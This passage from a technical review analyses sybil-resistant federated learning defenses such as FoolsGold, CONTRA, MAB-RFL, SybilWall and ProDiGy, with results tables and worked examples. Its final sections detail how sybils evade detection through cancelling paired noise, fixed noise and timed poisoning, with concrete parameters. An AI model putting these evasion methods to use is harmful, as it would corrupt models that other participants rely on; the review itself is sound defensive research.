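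| Multi-Krum | 77.8% | 98.2% |
| Both | 91.6% | 0.21% |

Multi-Krum alone could discard only one update per round, so the sybils' attack succeeded. FoolsGold alone kept the attack rate near zero, but its accuracy was over 20 points lower than that of the two defenses combined. Fung and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the lone attacker, which FoolsGold failed to detect, but they do not explain why this attacker reduced accuracy without raising the attack rate.

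Combining FoolsGold with Multi-Krum worked very well in this test, but $f=1$ exactly matched the one lone attacker. Two unrelated lone attackers would exceed that setting. With no lone attacker, Multi-Krum still discards one update every round, and that update may be honest. In their first experiments with Multi-Krum, Fung and colleagues saw that it could remove every update for a class when each client held data from only one class. They did not report how the combination performs without a lone attacker. Adding Multi-Krum also brings back the need to estimate the number of attackers, which FoolsGold was meant to avoid.

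### When clients' data overlap

To test whether FoolsGold needs honest clients to have very different data, Fung and colleagues varied how clients' data were distributed across classes in MNIST and VGGFace2. Each client drew part of its data evenly from all classes and the rest from a single class. The evenly drawn share was set to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% for the ten honest clients and, independently, for the five sybils, giving 25 combinations per dataset. The sybils labeled all their 0s as 1s (or, for faces, one person as another), so their data were entirely mislabeled at 0% but only about 10% mislabeled at 100%.

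The attack essentially failed in every MNIST and VGGFace2 test. The attack rate never exceeded 0.3% on MNIST. Fung and colleagues state that it stayed below 1% on VGGFace2, although one cell of their printed grid shows 1.2%.

The server could still recognize sybils whose data were 90% honest, probably because examples change the parameters in proportion to the model's error on them. Once the model classifies most images correctly, honest examples have little effect on an update, while a mislabeled 0 keeps producing a large change as long as the attack is failing. The mislabeled examples can therefore dominate the sybils' updates even when they are a small part of the data.

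The grid contains attack rates but no accuracies, so it doesn't show whether honest clients with similar data kept their influence. A different overlap test in the first version of the 2018 paper suggests they sometimes didn't. In that test, five sybils attacked while each honest client held its own class and a growing number of its neighbors' classes. Accuracy on MNIST, KDDCup99 and Amazon fell as the overlap increased, and Fung and colleagues attributed this to the server mistaking honest clients for sybils. When every client held all classes, accuracy was good on MNIST and Amazon but very poor on KDDCup99. The attack rate on KDDCup99 was also high at 60% and 80% overlap.

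Fung and colleagues suspected that KDDCup99 did worse because it has only 41 features, so updates from the same class can differ less. The later version and the 2020 paper replace this test with a grid that does not include KDDCup99. Fung and colleagues' statement that attackers cannot subvert FoolsGold by changing how their data are distributed is therefore based on the two datasets in the grid.

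### Mixed data, small batches and missing steps

Sybils have simple ways to make their updates less similar, such as mixing honest examples into their poisoned data. On MNIST, Fung and colleagues tried shares of poisoned data from 20% to 80%, and the attack rate never exceeded 0.3%. Filling the rest of the data with a second attack, 4s labeled as 9s, didn't help the sybils either. They can also use small batches, which make their updates noisier. With five sybils and batch sizes from 1 to 100, the attack rate stayed near zero except on Amazon with a batch size of 1, where it reached 4.76%.

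Combining the two measures was more effective, at least against a server without update histories. Fung and colleagues found this when they removed individual steps of FoolsGold to see what each contributes. They chose a different attack for each step. For the history, five sybils attacked MNIST with 80% poisoned data and a batch size of 1. For pardoning, they used the attack that labels malicious traffic as normal, and for the logit step the one with 990 sybils. Fung and colleagues report the following:

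| | Overall error | Attack rate | Error on target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 sybils, full method | 13.6% | 0.26% | 13.2% |
| Without history | 17.8% | 35.3% | 12.3% |
| KDDCup99, full method | 4.1% | 0.57% | 19.7% |
| Without pardoning | 19.8% | 0% | 99.9% |
| MNIST, 990 sybils, full method | 15.6% | 0.18% | 17.1% |
| Without logit | 47.3% | 92.9% | 19.1% |

On KDDCup99, the target class, which is the label the attackers want the model to give, is normal traffic. The honest client that holds this class resembles the attackers because their examples are all labeled normal. Without pardoning, this client lost practically all its influence, and the model almost never classified normal traffic correctly. Normal traffic makes up about 20% of the data, so these misclassifications account for nearly all of the increase in overall error.

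Without the logit step, the 990 sybils outweighed the honest clients because there were so many of them. At the rescaled weight of 0.021 from the earlier four-client example, they would together count as much as 21 honest clients, and there were only ten. The overall error rose far more than misclassified 1s alone could explain, so the attack also made the model worse at recognizing other digits. Even the full method had a 15.6% error here, compared with 9% for 990 sybils in the slides. Fung and colleagues don't explain the difference, and the settings may have differed.

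The result for the history matters most for the rest of the evaluation, because most other experiments ran with the history off. An attacker can choose a batch size of 1 and mix in honest data, so the low attack rates in the main experiments do not show that a server can do without a history. It is also unclear how the separate tests of mixed data and small batches were run. The later version of the 2018 paper says the history detected sybils that mix their data, but its general description implies that the history was off.

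### What the experimental design leaves open

The main experiments also left out the feature importances, so they tested a simpler method than the papers describe. This version compares current updates, then applies pardoning and the logit step. It worked against sybils that made no special effort to look different from one another. Fung and colleagues found that sybils with carefully chosen perturbations or timing could defeat FoolsGold in some configurations.

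No experiment had more than 50 honest clients. Since FoolsGold uses each client's closest match, a larger system gives every honest client more chances to resemble another client. Fifty honest clients form 1,225 pairs, and 10,000 form about 50 million. The experiments with 990 sybils don't address this problem because they add attackers, not honest clients. The finding that FoolsGold doesn't harm training when there is no attack is therefore well supported only for small systems.

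The evidence on deep learning is also limited. The two networks were pretrained on ImageNet and had to distinguish only ten people. The server compared only the output layer, and the sybils trained in the ordinary way, without trying to confine their attack to earlier layers. Comparing the output layer can be enough under these conditions, but the results do not establish that it would be enough for a large network trained from scratch or against an attacker who knows which layer the server examines.

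Fung and colleagues showed that FoolsGold can catch noisy sybils and that it can stop attacks when honest clients' data overlap, but not that one configuration can do both while preserving honest clients' influence. This may be the most important gap in their tests. Adding up updates over many rounds exposes noisy sybils, but it should also make honest clients with similar data look more alike than they do in any one round. The test that showed the history's value used MNIST clients with one digit each by default, and the overlap grid ran without a history, according to the general description of the settings.

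## Other defenses that use similarity against sybils

FoolsGold scores each client by its similarity to the one other client it most resembles, allows suspected sybils to take part in later rounds, and requires the server to see every client's updates. Later defenses change one or more of these features but keep the assumption that sybils resemble each other. Some also assume that honest clients resemble each other and attackers stand out. ProDiGy, a 2025 defense, combines both assumptions in one score.

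### Looking for groups instead of pairs

One close match is weak evidence of an attack, since some honest clients will resemble each other in any large system. Awan, Luo and Li (2021), in *CONTRA*, therefore average each client's $k$ highest similarities:

$$\tau_i = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \,\in\, \text{top } k} cs_{ij}$$

The server compares update histories on the output layer and then computes weights as in FoolsGold, with $\tau_i$ in place of the highest similarity.

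Suppose five sybils have a similarity of 0.98 to each other, two honest clients have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, and all other similarities are 0. FoolsGold gives each honest client a raw weight of 0.1. With $k=4$, each honest client's average similarity is 0.225, so its raw weight rises to 0.775, while each sybil's raw weight stays at 0.02.

The choice of $k$ matters a great deal, however. With $k=10$, each sybil's four close matches are averaged with six zeros, which gives 0.39, and the sybils end up with a final weight of about 0.94. Awan and colleagues suggest basing $k$ on the estimated number of attackers, which FoolsGold does not need. (Their pseudocode also includes pardoning, but it computes the weights from the values of $\tau_i$ before pardoning, so as printed the step has no effect.)

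Wan, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Shielding Federated Learning*, search for groups more directly. Their method, MAB-RFL, treats clients as points in a graph and links two of them in round $t$ if their current updates satisfy

$$\cos(\Delta_{i,t}, \Delta_{j,t}) \geq \max\{c_{\max}\, e^{(1-t)/20},\; c_{\min}\}$$

Wan and colleagues lower the threshold from $c_{\max}$ to $c_{\min}$ because they found that honest updates become less similar as training goes on. On MNIST they set the two values to 0.7 and 0.3, so the threshold reaches its minimum in round 18. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photos in ten classes, they used 0.3 and 0.1.

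The server then rejects all clients in the largest connected group. Two clients belong to the same group if a chain of links connects them, even if their own updates are not similar. Each client's update is either counted or rejected in that round, whereas FoolsGold can also give updates intermediate weights.

Since the server rejects only the largest group, a smaller group of sybils with a different goal passes this check. The rule also has no minimum group size, so even when there are no sybils, the server would reject the largest group of honest clients in every round, or one client if it finds no links.

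A second check deals with attackers who don't resemble each other. For each client, the server keeps a running total in which older updates fade:

$$m_{i,t} = \Delta_{i,t} + \lambda^{t-t_i}\, m_{i,t_i}$$

Here $t_i$ is the last round in which client $i$ took part. Wan and colleagues set $\lambda = 0.1$, so an update counts at most a tenth as much one round later. The server scales these vectors to length 1, uses principal component analysis to find the main directions in which they differ, and splits the clients into two clusters. If the clusters' average vectors point in directions that differ enough, the server rejects the smaller cluster. It then averages the remaining vectors and multiplies the result by the average length of the remaining updates. A single unusually large update therefore has much less effect than it would in FoolsGold, which ignores length.

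Wan and colleagues tested MAB-RFL with 50 clients and non-IID data. In one of their attacks, "A Little Is Enough", all attackers send the same update, which is the average of the honest updates shifted slightly in every parameter. With 24 malicious clients, MAB-RFL reached 73.68% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The best of five other defenses reached 40.59%, and the other four were at 10%, which is no better than guessing. Without an attack, MAB-RFL reached 76.33% and plain averaging 77.02%, so rejecting a group in every round lowered accuracy by only 0.69 percentage points in this setting.

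They also tested an attacker who knows about the group check and uses decoys. Half of the attacker's clients send the harmful update and the other half copy an honest client. If the server selects all 24 of the attacker's clients, the 12 decoys and the client they copy form a group of 13. The server rejects this group, and the 12 harmful updates pass the first check. Accuracy fell to 67.90%, still higher than the best rival's 60.35%.

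Wan and colleagues did not test FoolsGold, so their results don't show whether MAB-RFL improves on it. They also measured overall accuracy, not the attack rate. Even their label-flipping attack changed the labels of all classes, whereas FoolsGold is meant for targeted attacks.

### Choosing who takes part

A sybil with weight 0 can't influence the model, but it still takes a place that an honest client could have filled. In a small experiment, Wan and colleagues had the server select 10 of 50 clients per round, with 15 malicious clients among the 50. In one run, the server selected clients at random and discarded every malicious update. In another, it selected only honest clients. The model learned more slowly in the first run, and its final accuracy was about 5% lower.

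MAB-RFL therefore uses the results of its two checks to decide which clients to select in later rounds. The name refers to the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and must balance trying new machines against playing those that have paid well. The server counts how often each client has passed ($B_i$) and failed ($M_i$), starting both counts at 1. In each round, it draws a selection probability for each client from the distribution $\text{Beta}(B_i, M_i)$, whose mean is $B_i/(B_i+M_i)$. This mean is 0.5 for a new client, 0.91 after nine passes and no failures, and 0.09 after nine failures and no passes. The draws vary more for clients with a short record, so the server keeps giving them chances to be selected.

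CONTRA uses a reputation score $r_i$ that starts at 1. The server subtracts a small amount (0.1 for images) if $\tau_i$ is above a fixed threshold, adds the same amount otherwise, and then divides all scores by the largest. If the server selects a share $C$ of the clients per round, client $i$'s selection probability is

$$p_i = C + \lambda r_i, \qquad \lambda = C(1-C)$$

With $C = 0.1$, this probability ranges from 0.10 to 0.19, so a client with a reputation of 0 still has more than half the chance of one with a perfect reputation. But Awan and colleagues also write that the server ranks clients by $p_i$ and selects those at the top. Taken literally, this means the server would keep selecting the clients that pass in the first round, because they would rank above those it hasn't tried yet. The model would then learn from only a few clients' data.

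Keeping records of absent clients also lets CONTRA match two sybils that never take part in the same round, because its server compares each selected client with the stored sums of all other clients. A server that compares only the clients present can match sybils with each other only when it selects at least two in the same round. If 5 of 100 clients are sybils and the server selects 10 at random, there is a 92% chance that a given round includes at most one sybil.

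Both selection schemes depend on attackers keeping their identities. *FLAegis* (Mármol Campos, González-Vidal and colleagues, 2025) criticizes MAB-RFL for assuming that the same clients attack in every round. Sybils can also rejoin under new names. In MAB-RFL, rejoining would raise the average selection probability of a sybil with nine failures from 0.09 to 0.5, and in CONTRA it would reset the sybil's reputation to 1. Unless new identities are hard to obtain, a bad record therefore harms a wrongly suspected honest client, who has no reason to change identity, more than it harms an attacker.

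### CONTRA against FoolsGold

Awan and colleagues compared CONTRA with FoolsGold in larger systems than Fung and colleagues had used. They divided MNIST and CIFAR-10 among 100 clients each, and a set of loan records among 50 clients, one for each US state. The server selected 10% of the clients per round. In the label-flipping tests, between 5% and 50% of the clients were malicious, and the class distributions in the image data ranged from extremely uneven to almost IID. The label-flipping figures below are averages over all these settings. In the backdoor tests, 33% of the clients were malicious and the image data were close to IID.

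| | FoolsGold accuracy | CONTRA accuracy | FoolsGold attack rate | CONTRA attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping, MNIST | 77.41% | 82.15% | 2.66% | 0.87% |
| Label flipping, CIFAR-10 | 73.85% | 78.03% | 2.94% | 0.82% |
| Label flipping, loans | 77.75% | 82.30% | 4.04% | 1.00% |
| Backdoor, MNIST | 81.4% | 87.4% | 18% | 2.86% |
| Backdoor, CIFAR-10 | 79.6% | 82% | 3.85% | 0.9% |
| Backdoor, loans | 81.29% | 83.2% | 6.14% | 1.95% |

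CONTRA did better in every row. For label flipping, the 70% cut in attack rate that Awan and colleagues emphasize is a fall from about 3% to 1%. FoolsGold had already stopped most of that attack, so the gain of four to five points in accuracy matters more. The MNIST backdoor is the only case in which FoolsGold let through a substantial attack and CONTRA did not.

The reason CONTRA did better is less clear. It differs from FoolsGold in averaging several similarities and in selecting clients by reputation, and Awan and colleagues did not test the two changes separately. They also got somewhat worse results for FoolsGold than Fung and colleagues did. When they repeated the MNIST test with ten honest clients and five sybils that all drew evenly from every class, they measured an attack rate of 6.7%, compared with at most 0.3% for any mixture in the original tests. Differences in implementation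 may therefore account for part of the gap between the two defenses.

Like FoolsGold, CONTRA struggles against lone attackers. When Awan and colleagues reduced the number of malicious clients from 20 to 1, the attack rate rose from 1.9% to 8.43% and accuracy fell from 85.22% to 81.23%. Adding Multi-Krum lowered the attack rate to 2.7% and restored most of the accuracy, much as it did for FoolsGold.

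### Networks without a server

Decentralized learning has no server. Each participant, or node, trains a model, sends it to its neighbors in a network, and averages the models it receives with its own. A node could run FoolsGold on its neighbors' models, but an attacker can place sybils so that each honest node has only one as a neighbor, and so has no other sybil to compare it with.

SybilWall, a defense from *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (Werthenbach and Pouwelse, 2023), lets nodes compare their neighbors with more distant nodes. In each round, every node signs the sum of all the models it has trained and sends it to its neighbors, along with one sum it has received from another node. It picks this second sum at random, favoring sums that have traveled a short distance. Each further step multiplies the chance of selection by $e^{-0.8} \approx 0.45$. The signatures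 prevent nodes from altering the sums they pass on.

Each node then runs a modified version of FoolsGold on all the sums it has collected. Among other nodes' models, it gives weight only to those of its direct neighbors. It uses distant nodes' sums for comparison, so a neighboring sybil loses influence if it resembles a sybil elsewhere in the network. The node leaves its own model out of the comparison and gives it the maximum weight.

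SybilWall compares models instead of updates because a node can't verify which model a neighbor started from. If nodes reported their own starting models, a sybil could invent one to make its update look like anything it wanted. But models are less informative to compare because all nodes' models have much in common. Suppose two honest models share a part of length 10 and each has an individual part of length 1, with all parts perpendicular. Their similarity is $100/101 \approx 0.99$, well above the level at which FoolsGold normally rejects clients. The method can still work because it divides by the largest raw weight. If honest nodes have a raw weight of 0.01 and identical sybils have 0, the honest nodes end up with 1. However, the division also magnifies small differences among honest nodes. Ignoring pardoning, an honest node with a similarity of 0.995 would lose half its influence.

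Werthenbach and Pouwelse compared SybilWall with FoolsGold and several robust aggregation rules on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, in a network of 99 honest nodes with strongly non-IID data. When each honest node had one link to a sybil on average, SybilWall had the highest accuracy under label flipping and, like some of the other methods, kept that attack's success low. It did less well against the backdoor attack, which became steadily more successful as training went on. When the average was four links, most of the robust rules failed, but FoolsGold and SybilWall stopped the attacks. This fits the reasoning behind SybilWall, because a node with several sybil neighbors can compare them without help from the rest of the network.

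On MNIST, giving the attacker more links to honest nodes made its attacks less successful. A lone attacker remains a problem, and combining SybilWall with the median or Krum made attacks less successful but also lowered accuracy.

These tests assume that the attacker lacks the computing power to train a separate model for each sybil. All sybils therefore send the same model, which is the easiest case for any similarity-based defense. Werthenbach and Pouwelse acknowledge that an attacker with many real devices, such as a click farm, would violate this assumption.

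### Agreement as evidence of honesty or collusion

MAB-RFL treats agreement between clients as a sign of collusion in its first check and as a sign of honesty in its second. The first check rejects a group of clients because they are too similar, and the second rejects a cluster because it differs from the majority. Agreement suggests collusion if honest clients have diverse data and the attackers all send nearly the same update, but it suggests honesty if honest clients have similar data and attackers are a minority.

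An experiment in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) shows how much these conditions matter. It measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. When the sybils were identical, FoolsGold kept the AUC at 0.888 even with 60% sybils, and it was the only defense based on the content of updates that held up at every share of sybils. When the sybils added independent noise, their updates were less alike than those of the honest hospitals, and FoolsGold failed. Krum, which favors updates that are close to each other, kept the AUC at 0.897 against the same noisy sybils as long as they were a minority.

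Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar (2025) try to use both interpretations of similarity at once in *PRODIGY*. In their method, ProDiGy, a client should be reasonably close to many others but not suspiciously close to a few.

Let $N$ be the number of clients and $f$ the number of attackers, which the server has to know and which must be below $N/2$. For each client $k$, the server sorts the other clients by the squared distance between their updates and $k$'s. Let $\delta_{k,i}$ be the squared distance to the $i$-th nearest. The proximity score is

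$$s_p(k) = \frac{1}{\sum_{i=f}^{N-f-1} \delta_{k,i}}$$

The sum leaves out the $f-1$ nearest clients and the $f$ farthest. An attacker has at most $f-1$ accomplices, so it can't improve its score by having them all send identical updates. Leaving out the farthest clients keeps attackers from lowering an honest client's score by sending extreme updates.

For the dissimilarity score, the server takes the set $\mathcal{N}_f(k)$, which consists of client $k$ and its $f-1$ nearest neighbors. It computes the mean $\mu$ of their updates and their standard deviation $\sigma$, the square root of the average squared distance from that mean:

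$$s_d(k) = \frac{\sigma(\mathcal{N}_f(k))}{\lVert \mu(\mathcal{N}_f(k)) \rVert}$$

This score is close to 0 if a client and its nearest neighbors send almost the same update. Dividing by the length of the mean makes the score independent of scale, so sybils can't raise it by making all their updates longer.

The server multiplies the two scores and sets the $f$ lowest products to 0. The remaining products become the client weights $s(k)$ in a weighted average:

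$$\frac{\sum_k s(k)\,\Delta_k}{\sum_k s(k)}$$

ProDiGy keeps no history on the server. In some experiments, clients sent a running average of their own recent updates, but malicious clients could send anything instead.

### An example with ten clients

Suppose there are seven honest clients and three sybils, so that $N=10$ and $f=3$. Each honest update is the sum of a part shared by all honest updates and an individual part, both of length 1. Each sybil update is the sum of a part shared by all sybil updates, which has length 0.7 and points toward the attacker's goal, and an individual part of length 0.1. The two shared parts and all the individual parts are perpendicular to each other. The squared distance is then 2 between two honest updates, 0.02 between two sybil updates and about 2.5 between an honest update and a sybil update.

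Krum would select a sybil, whose score is $2 \times 0.02 + 3 \times 2.5 = 7.54$, compared with $5 \times 2 = 10$ for an honest client.

ProDiGy's proximity score uses only the third to sixth nearest neighbors. For a sybil, these are all honest clients, so the sum is $4 \times 2.5 = 10$. For an honest client, they are also honest clients, and the sum is $4 \times 2 = 8$. The dissimilarity score separates the groups much more clearly:

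| | Proximity | Dissimilarity | Product | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each honest client | 0.125 | 0.707 | 0.088 | 1/7 |
| Each sybil | 0.100 | 0.116 | 0.012 | 0 |

FoolsGold would also reject the sybils here, because their cosine similarity to one another is 0.98, compared with 0.5 between honest clients. Dividing each client's raw weight by the largest one leaves the honest clients with their full influence.

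Sybils can get a better proximity score by staying close to the honest average. If each sybil update also contains the honest clients' common part, and the sybils' own common part shrinks to 0.5, the sybils are closer to the honest clients than the honest clients are to each other. Their proximity score is then 0.198, compared with 0.138 for an honest client. The server still rejects them because their dissimilarity score is only 0.07, compared with 0.48 for an honest client.

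The result is sensitive to $f$, and overestimating it can be worse than underestimating it. If the original example had only two sybils and eight honest clients but the server still used $f=3$, each sybil's set $\mathcal{N}_3$ would include an honest client, whose very different update would raise the sybil's dissimilarity score to 1.12. The sybils would then have the highest products. The server would set three honest clients' weights to 0 and give the two sybils about a third of the total weight, compared with a fifth under a plain average. With four sybils and $f=3$, one sybil escapes rejection but receives only 3% of the weight. Setting $f$ high as a precaution could therefore help a small group of sybils.

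Ergisi and colleagues acknowledge that ProDiGy works best with an accurate estimate of $f$. In their experiments the server used the true number of attackers.

### How ProDiGy performed

They tested it mainly against robust aggregation rules, and not against FoolsGold. To strengthen these rules, they first replaced each update with the average of its nearest neighbors. The following accuracies are for FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters divided by writer, with 100 clients, 30 of them malicious:

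| | A Little Is Enough | Label flipping | Sign flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 4.0% | 76.0% | 87.3% |
| Krum | 4.0% | 88.2% | 80.6% |
| Centered clipping | 22.4% | 87.9% | 82.9% |
| ProDiGy | 87.5% | 88.0% | 79.2% |

(Centered clipping limits how far any update can pull the result from that of the previous round.)

ProDiGy's advantage is largest against A Little Is Enough, where all attackers send an identical update close to the honest average. On strongly non-IID CIFAR-10 data with three attackers among ten clients, it reached 66.1% accuracy, compared with 23.7% for the best other method. ProDiGy does better here because it penalizes uniformity, which also helps in the example where sybils stay close to the honest average.

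ProDiGy does worst against sign flipping, in which each attacker computes an honest update on its own data and sends it with the sign reversed. Since the attackers have different data, their updates also differ, so there is no uniformity for the dissimilarity score to penalize. The proximity score doesn't reliably help either. Ergisi and colleagues examined one round on CIFAR-10 and found that an honest client's update could be closer to a malicious update than to another honest one. In the FEMNIST test, a plain average did better than ProDiGy and both other defenses in the table.

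ProDiGy can also reduce accuracy when nobody attacks, because the server always discards $f$ clients. On non-IID CIFAR-10 data, in a run where clients sent running averages of their updates, it reached 66.2% accuracy without an attack, compared with 69.9% for plain averaging.

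## How sybils hide their similarity with noise and timing

In most of the experiments so far, the sybils trained on poisoned data and sent the server the resulting updates unchanged. An attacker who knows that the server looks for similar updates can alter the sybils' updates before sending them, and Fung and colleagues designed two such attacks against their own defense. In one, sybils add noise that makes their updates point in different directions. In the other, they send harmful updates only in rounds when their histories are not too similar.

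### Noise that cancels out

Suppose an attacker wants two sybils to send the same update $a$. If both simply send $a$, their cosine similarity is 1 and FoolsGold gives them a weight of 0. The attacker instead draws a noise vector $z$ and has them send

$$u_1 = a + z, \qquad u_2 = a - z$$

The two updates still add up to $2a$. As long as the server gives both sybils the same weight, the model moves exactly as it would have without the noise. If $z$ is perpendicular to $a$ and $r$ times as long, the similarity of the two updates is

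$$\frac{\lVert a\rVert^2 - \lVert z\rVert^2}{\lVert a\rVert^2 + \lVert z\rVert^2} = \frac{1-r^2}{1+r^2}$$

The similarity is 0 when the noise is as long as $a$, and the sybils then look like two clients with unrelated data. Even noise 0.7 times as long as $a$ is normally enough to avoid a penalty, because it lowers the similarity to 0.34 and FoolsGold normally starts to reduce a client's weight only at about 0.38.

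Fung and colleagues describe evasion as a trade-off in which sybils that look less alike are also less focused on their goal. This is true of each sybil's update, but the pair loses nothing if one adds noise $z$ and the other subtracts it, because the noise cancels. The attacker does have to coordinate the two sybils. If the server gives them different weights $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, the model also moves by $(\alpha_1-\alpha_2)z$. If the server picks a few clients at random each round, one sybil will often take part without the other, and its noise stays in the model until the other takes part.

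For larger groups, Fung and colleagues suggest using several noise vectors that are perpendicular to each other, together with their negatives, so that all the noise adds up to zero. They point out that any two of these noise vectors have a similarity of 0 or -1. The updates are more alike than the noise vectors because they all contain $a$. For example, $a+z_1$ and $a+z_2$ have a similarity of $1/(1+r^2)$, where $r$ is the length of the noise divided by the length of $a$. If the noise is as long as $a$, the similarity is 0.5, and FoolsGold would halve the sybils' weight if at least one honest client resembles no other client. With noise 1.3 times as long as $a$, the similarity falls to 0.37 and the sybils keep their full weight.

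The same formula applies to sybils that do not coordinate their noise at all. Let sybil $i$ send $a+z_i$, where $z_i$ is random and $r$ times as long as $a$. In a model with thousands of parameters, a random vector is almost perpendicular to $a$ and to every other sybil's noise. The dot product of two sybils' updates is therefore close to $\lVert a\rVert^2$, while each update has a length of about $\sqrt{1+r^2}\,\lVert a\rVert$. The expected similarity is then approximately

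$$\frac{\lVert a\rVert^2}{(1+r^2)\lVert a\rVert^2} = \frac{1}{1+r^2}$$

Independent noise adds up more slowly than the attack, though it doesn't cancel exactly. With $m$ sybils, the sum of the common parts is $m$ times as long as $a$, while the sum of the noise is only $r\sqrt{m}$ times as long as $a$. At $r=1.3$, the leftover noise is 41% as long as the combined attack for ten sybils and 13% as long for 100.

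If the length of updates is limited, adding noise weakens a sybil's push toward the goal. When no update may be longer than $a$, a sybil with $r=1.3$ has to shrink its whole update, which leaves only 61% of its original push. But the attacker can make up for this by registering about two-thirds more sybils.

### What the update history averages out

The update history averages out deliberate noise only if the sybils draw new noise in each round. The noise then partly cancels, just as the randomness of small batches does, and after $T$ rounds the similarity of two histories is

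$$\frac{T^2}{T^2 + r^2T} = \frac{1}{1+r^2/T}$$

which approaches 1. But a sybil can also draw its noise once and add the same vector in every round. Its history is then $T(a+z_i)$, in which the noise grows as fast as the common part, and the similarity stays at $1/(1+r^2)$ however long training lasts.

When a pair of sybils adds new noise in each round, the similarity of their two histories is $(T-r^2)/(T+r^2)$, which also approaches 1 as $T$ grows. With fixed noise, the similarity never changes.

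| Similarity after | 1 round | 5 rounds | 10 rounds | 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise, $r=2$, new each round | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Independent noise, $r=2$, fixed | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Paired noise, $r=1$, new each round | 0 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Paired noise, $r=1$, fixed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A sybil that draws new independent noise each round could hide for longer by using longer noise vectors, but the length required grows with the square root of the number of rounds. To keep its similarity below 0.38 for 100 rounds, it would need noise about 13 times as long as $a$, which a check on update size should catch. Noise that stays fixed across rounds needs to be only 1.3 times as long as $a$.

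If sybils add independent fixed noise, it doesn't fully cancel when their updates are combined. The remainder pushes the model in the same direction every round and may reduce its general accuracy, which an attacker trying to stay unnoticed would want to avoid. Paired sybils don't have this problem because their noise cancels.

### Ignoring the parameters that hold the noise

FoolsGold also protects against noise by comparing clients only on the indicative features. If the sybils put their noise on parameters that hardly affect predictions, such as those for the black edges of MNIST images, this filter removes the noise and leaves only $a$, so the pair's similarity returns to 1.

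To test this, Fung and colleagues had a pair of sybils attack the MNIST classifier with perturbed updates and varied the share of parameters that the server compared, from 0.1% (8 of 7,840) to 100%. When the server compared all parameters, the attack succeeded. When it compared fewer than about 10%, the attack rate was near zero. At 1%, however, the model's accuracy began to suffer, because honest clients also look like colluders when the server compares so few parameters. Giving each parameter an importance instead of dropping some of them worked about as well as the best cutoff. (The 2020 paper describes the same test as a five-sybil attack in one sentence and as an attack by a pair in another.)

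Most of Fung and colleagues' other experiments ran without the filter, which for the MNIST classifier means comparing all parameters. An attacker who used paired noise could therefore have defeated the version of FoolsGold that produced most of the low attack rates on MNIST.

The filter protects the server only if the sybils put their noise on parameters that the filter doesn't select. Because the noise of a pair cancels, the attacker can instead put it on parameters that matter to the model. In an attack that labels 1s as 7s, for example, the sybils could add noise to the parameters for the digits 3 and 4, which are indicative but not needed for the attack. The sybils can rank the parameters just as the server does, because the filter selects them by their size in the global model, which every client receives. Neither version of the paper reports a test with noise on such parameters.

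Unlike a strict cutoff, weighting parameters by importance still lets those of low importance count a little, so the attacker can compensate with longer noise. If the noisy parameters have an importance of 0.01 and the others have an importance of 1, noise ten times as long as $a$ brings the similarity of the pair back to 0. The server would need to limit the length of updates to prevent this.

### Poisoning only part of the time

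The timing attack exploits the server's reliance on histories. Sybils know what they have sent, so they can keep copies of their histories and compute how similar these are. In each round, every sybil checks its highest similarity to another sybil. If this is above a threshold $M$, the sybil sends noise, which makes the histories less similar. Otherwise it sends the poisoned update.

A low threshold makes detection less likely, but the sybils then poison less often. A sybil that sends poison in one round out of four has about a quarter of the influence of an honest client that opposes the attack in every round. The attacker therefore needs four such sybils for each honest client that holds the targeted class.

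Fung and colleagues ran this attack with two sybils on MNIST, against a server that weighted parameters by importance. When the threshold $M$ was above 0.27, FoolsGold detected the sybils and removed their influence. At lower thresholds the sybils escaped detection, and the attack could succeed if there were enough of them. With $M=0.01$, the attacker needed at least ten sybils per opposing honest client, whereas in an undefended system the sybils only have to outnumber those clients. If 1,000 honest clients held the targeted class, the attacker would need at least 10,000 sybils.

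An idealized calculation gives a similar number. Suppose each sybil always sends the same noise vector in its noise rounds, as long as $a$ and perpendicular to both $a$ and the other sybil's noise. If the sybils poison in a share $p$ of the rounds, the similarity of their histories is

$$\frac{p^2}{p^2 + (1-p)^2}$$

For the similarity between two sybils to stay at 0.01, $p$ has to be about 0.09, so an attacker needs 11 sybils to match one honest client. If the two sybils send opposite noise vectors instead, they can poison in half of all rounds and still have a similarity of 0. An attacker may therefore need fewer than ten sybils per client, although weighting parameters by importance makes noise on unimportant parameters less useful.

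The measured limit of 0.27 is lower than the 0.38 at which FoolsGold normally starts to reduce weights. Fung and colleagues do not explain the difference. One possible reason is that sybils check their similarity before sending a poisoned update, and that single update can raise their similarity well past $M$, especially while their histories are short.

Fung and colleagues derived the figure of ten sybils from how often two sybils could poison, which leaves some uncertainty about larger groups. FoolsGold uses each client's closest match, so every sybil in a group of ten has to stay dissimilar from nine others at once. That requires more noise directions and possibly more rounds of noise.

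Fung and colleagues argue that an attacker would find it hard to choose $M$. The best value depends on the number of honest clients, the distribution of their data and the share of parameters that the server compares, none of which the attacker knows. But the attacker can correct a poor choice. Sybils receive the current model whenever they take part, so they can test how it classifies their own 1s and, if the attack isn't working, adjust the threshold or register more sybils.

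The server could make the attack harder by comparing each round's updates as well as the histories. Two sybils that poison in the same round would then stand out immediately. They could respond by taking turns, or by adding paired noise to their poisoned updates.

### Randomizing the comparison

Both attacks work better if the attacker knows exactly what the server compares. In the 2018 paper, Fung and colleagues therefore suggest randomizing part of the comparison. The server could build the history from a weighted random subset of past updates, or measure similarity on random subsets of what clients send. They did not test this and left it out of the 2020 version.

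Comparing a random selection of rounds or parameters would probably do little against fixed paired noise. If two sybils have a similarity of 0 in every round, their histories also have a similarity of 0 over any selection of rounds. For parameters, suppose that $a$ and $z$ each consist of 1,000 equally large entries, in different parameters, and that the server compares a random tenth of the parameters. The measured similarity would then mostly lie between -0.13 and 0.13. Smaller samples would make it vary more, but they also make honest clients look alike by chance, as happened when the server compared only 1% of the parameters.

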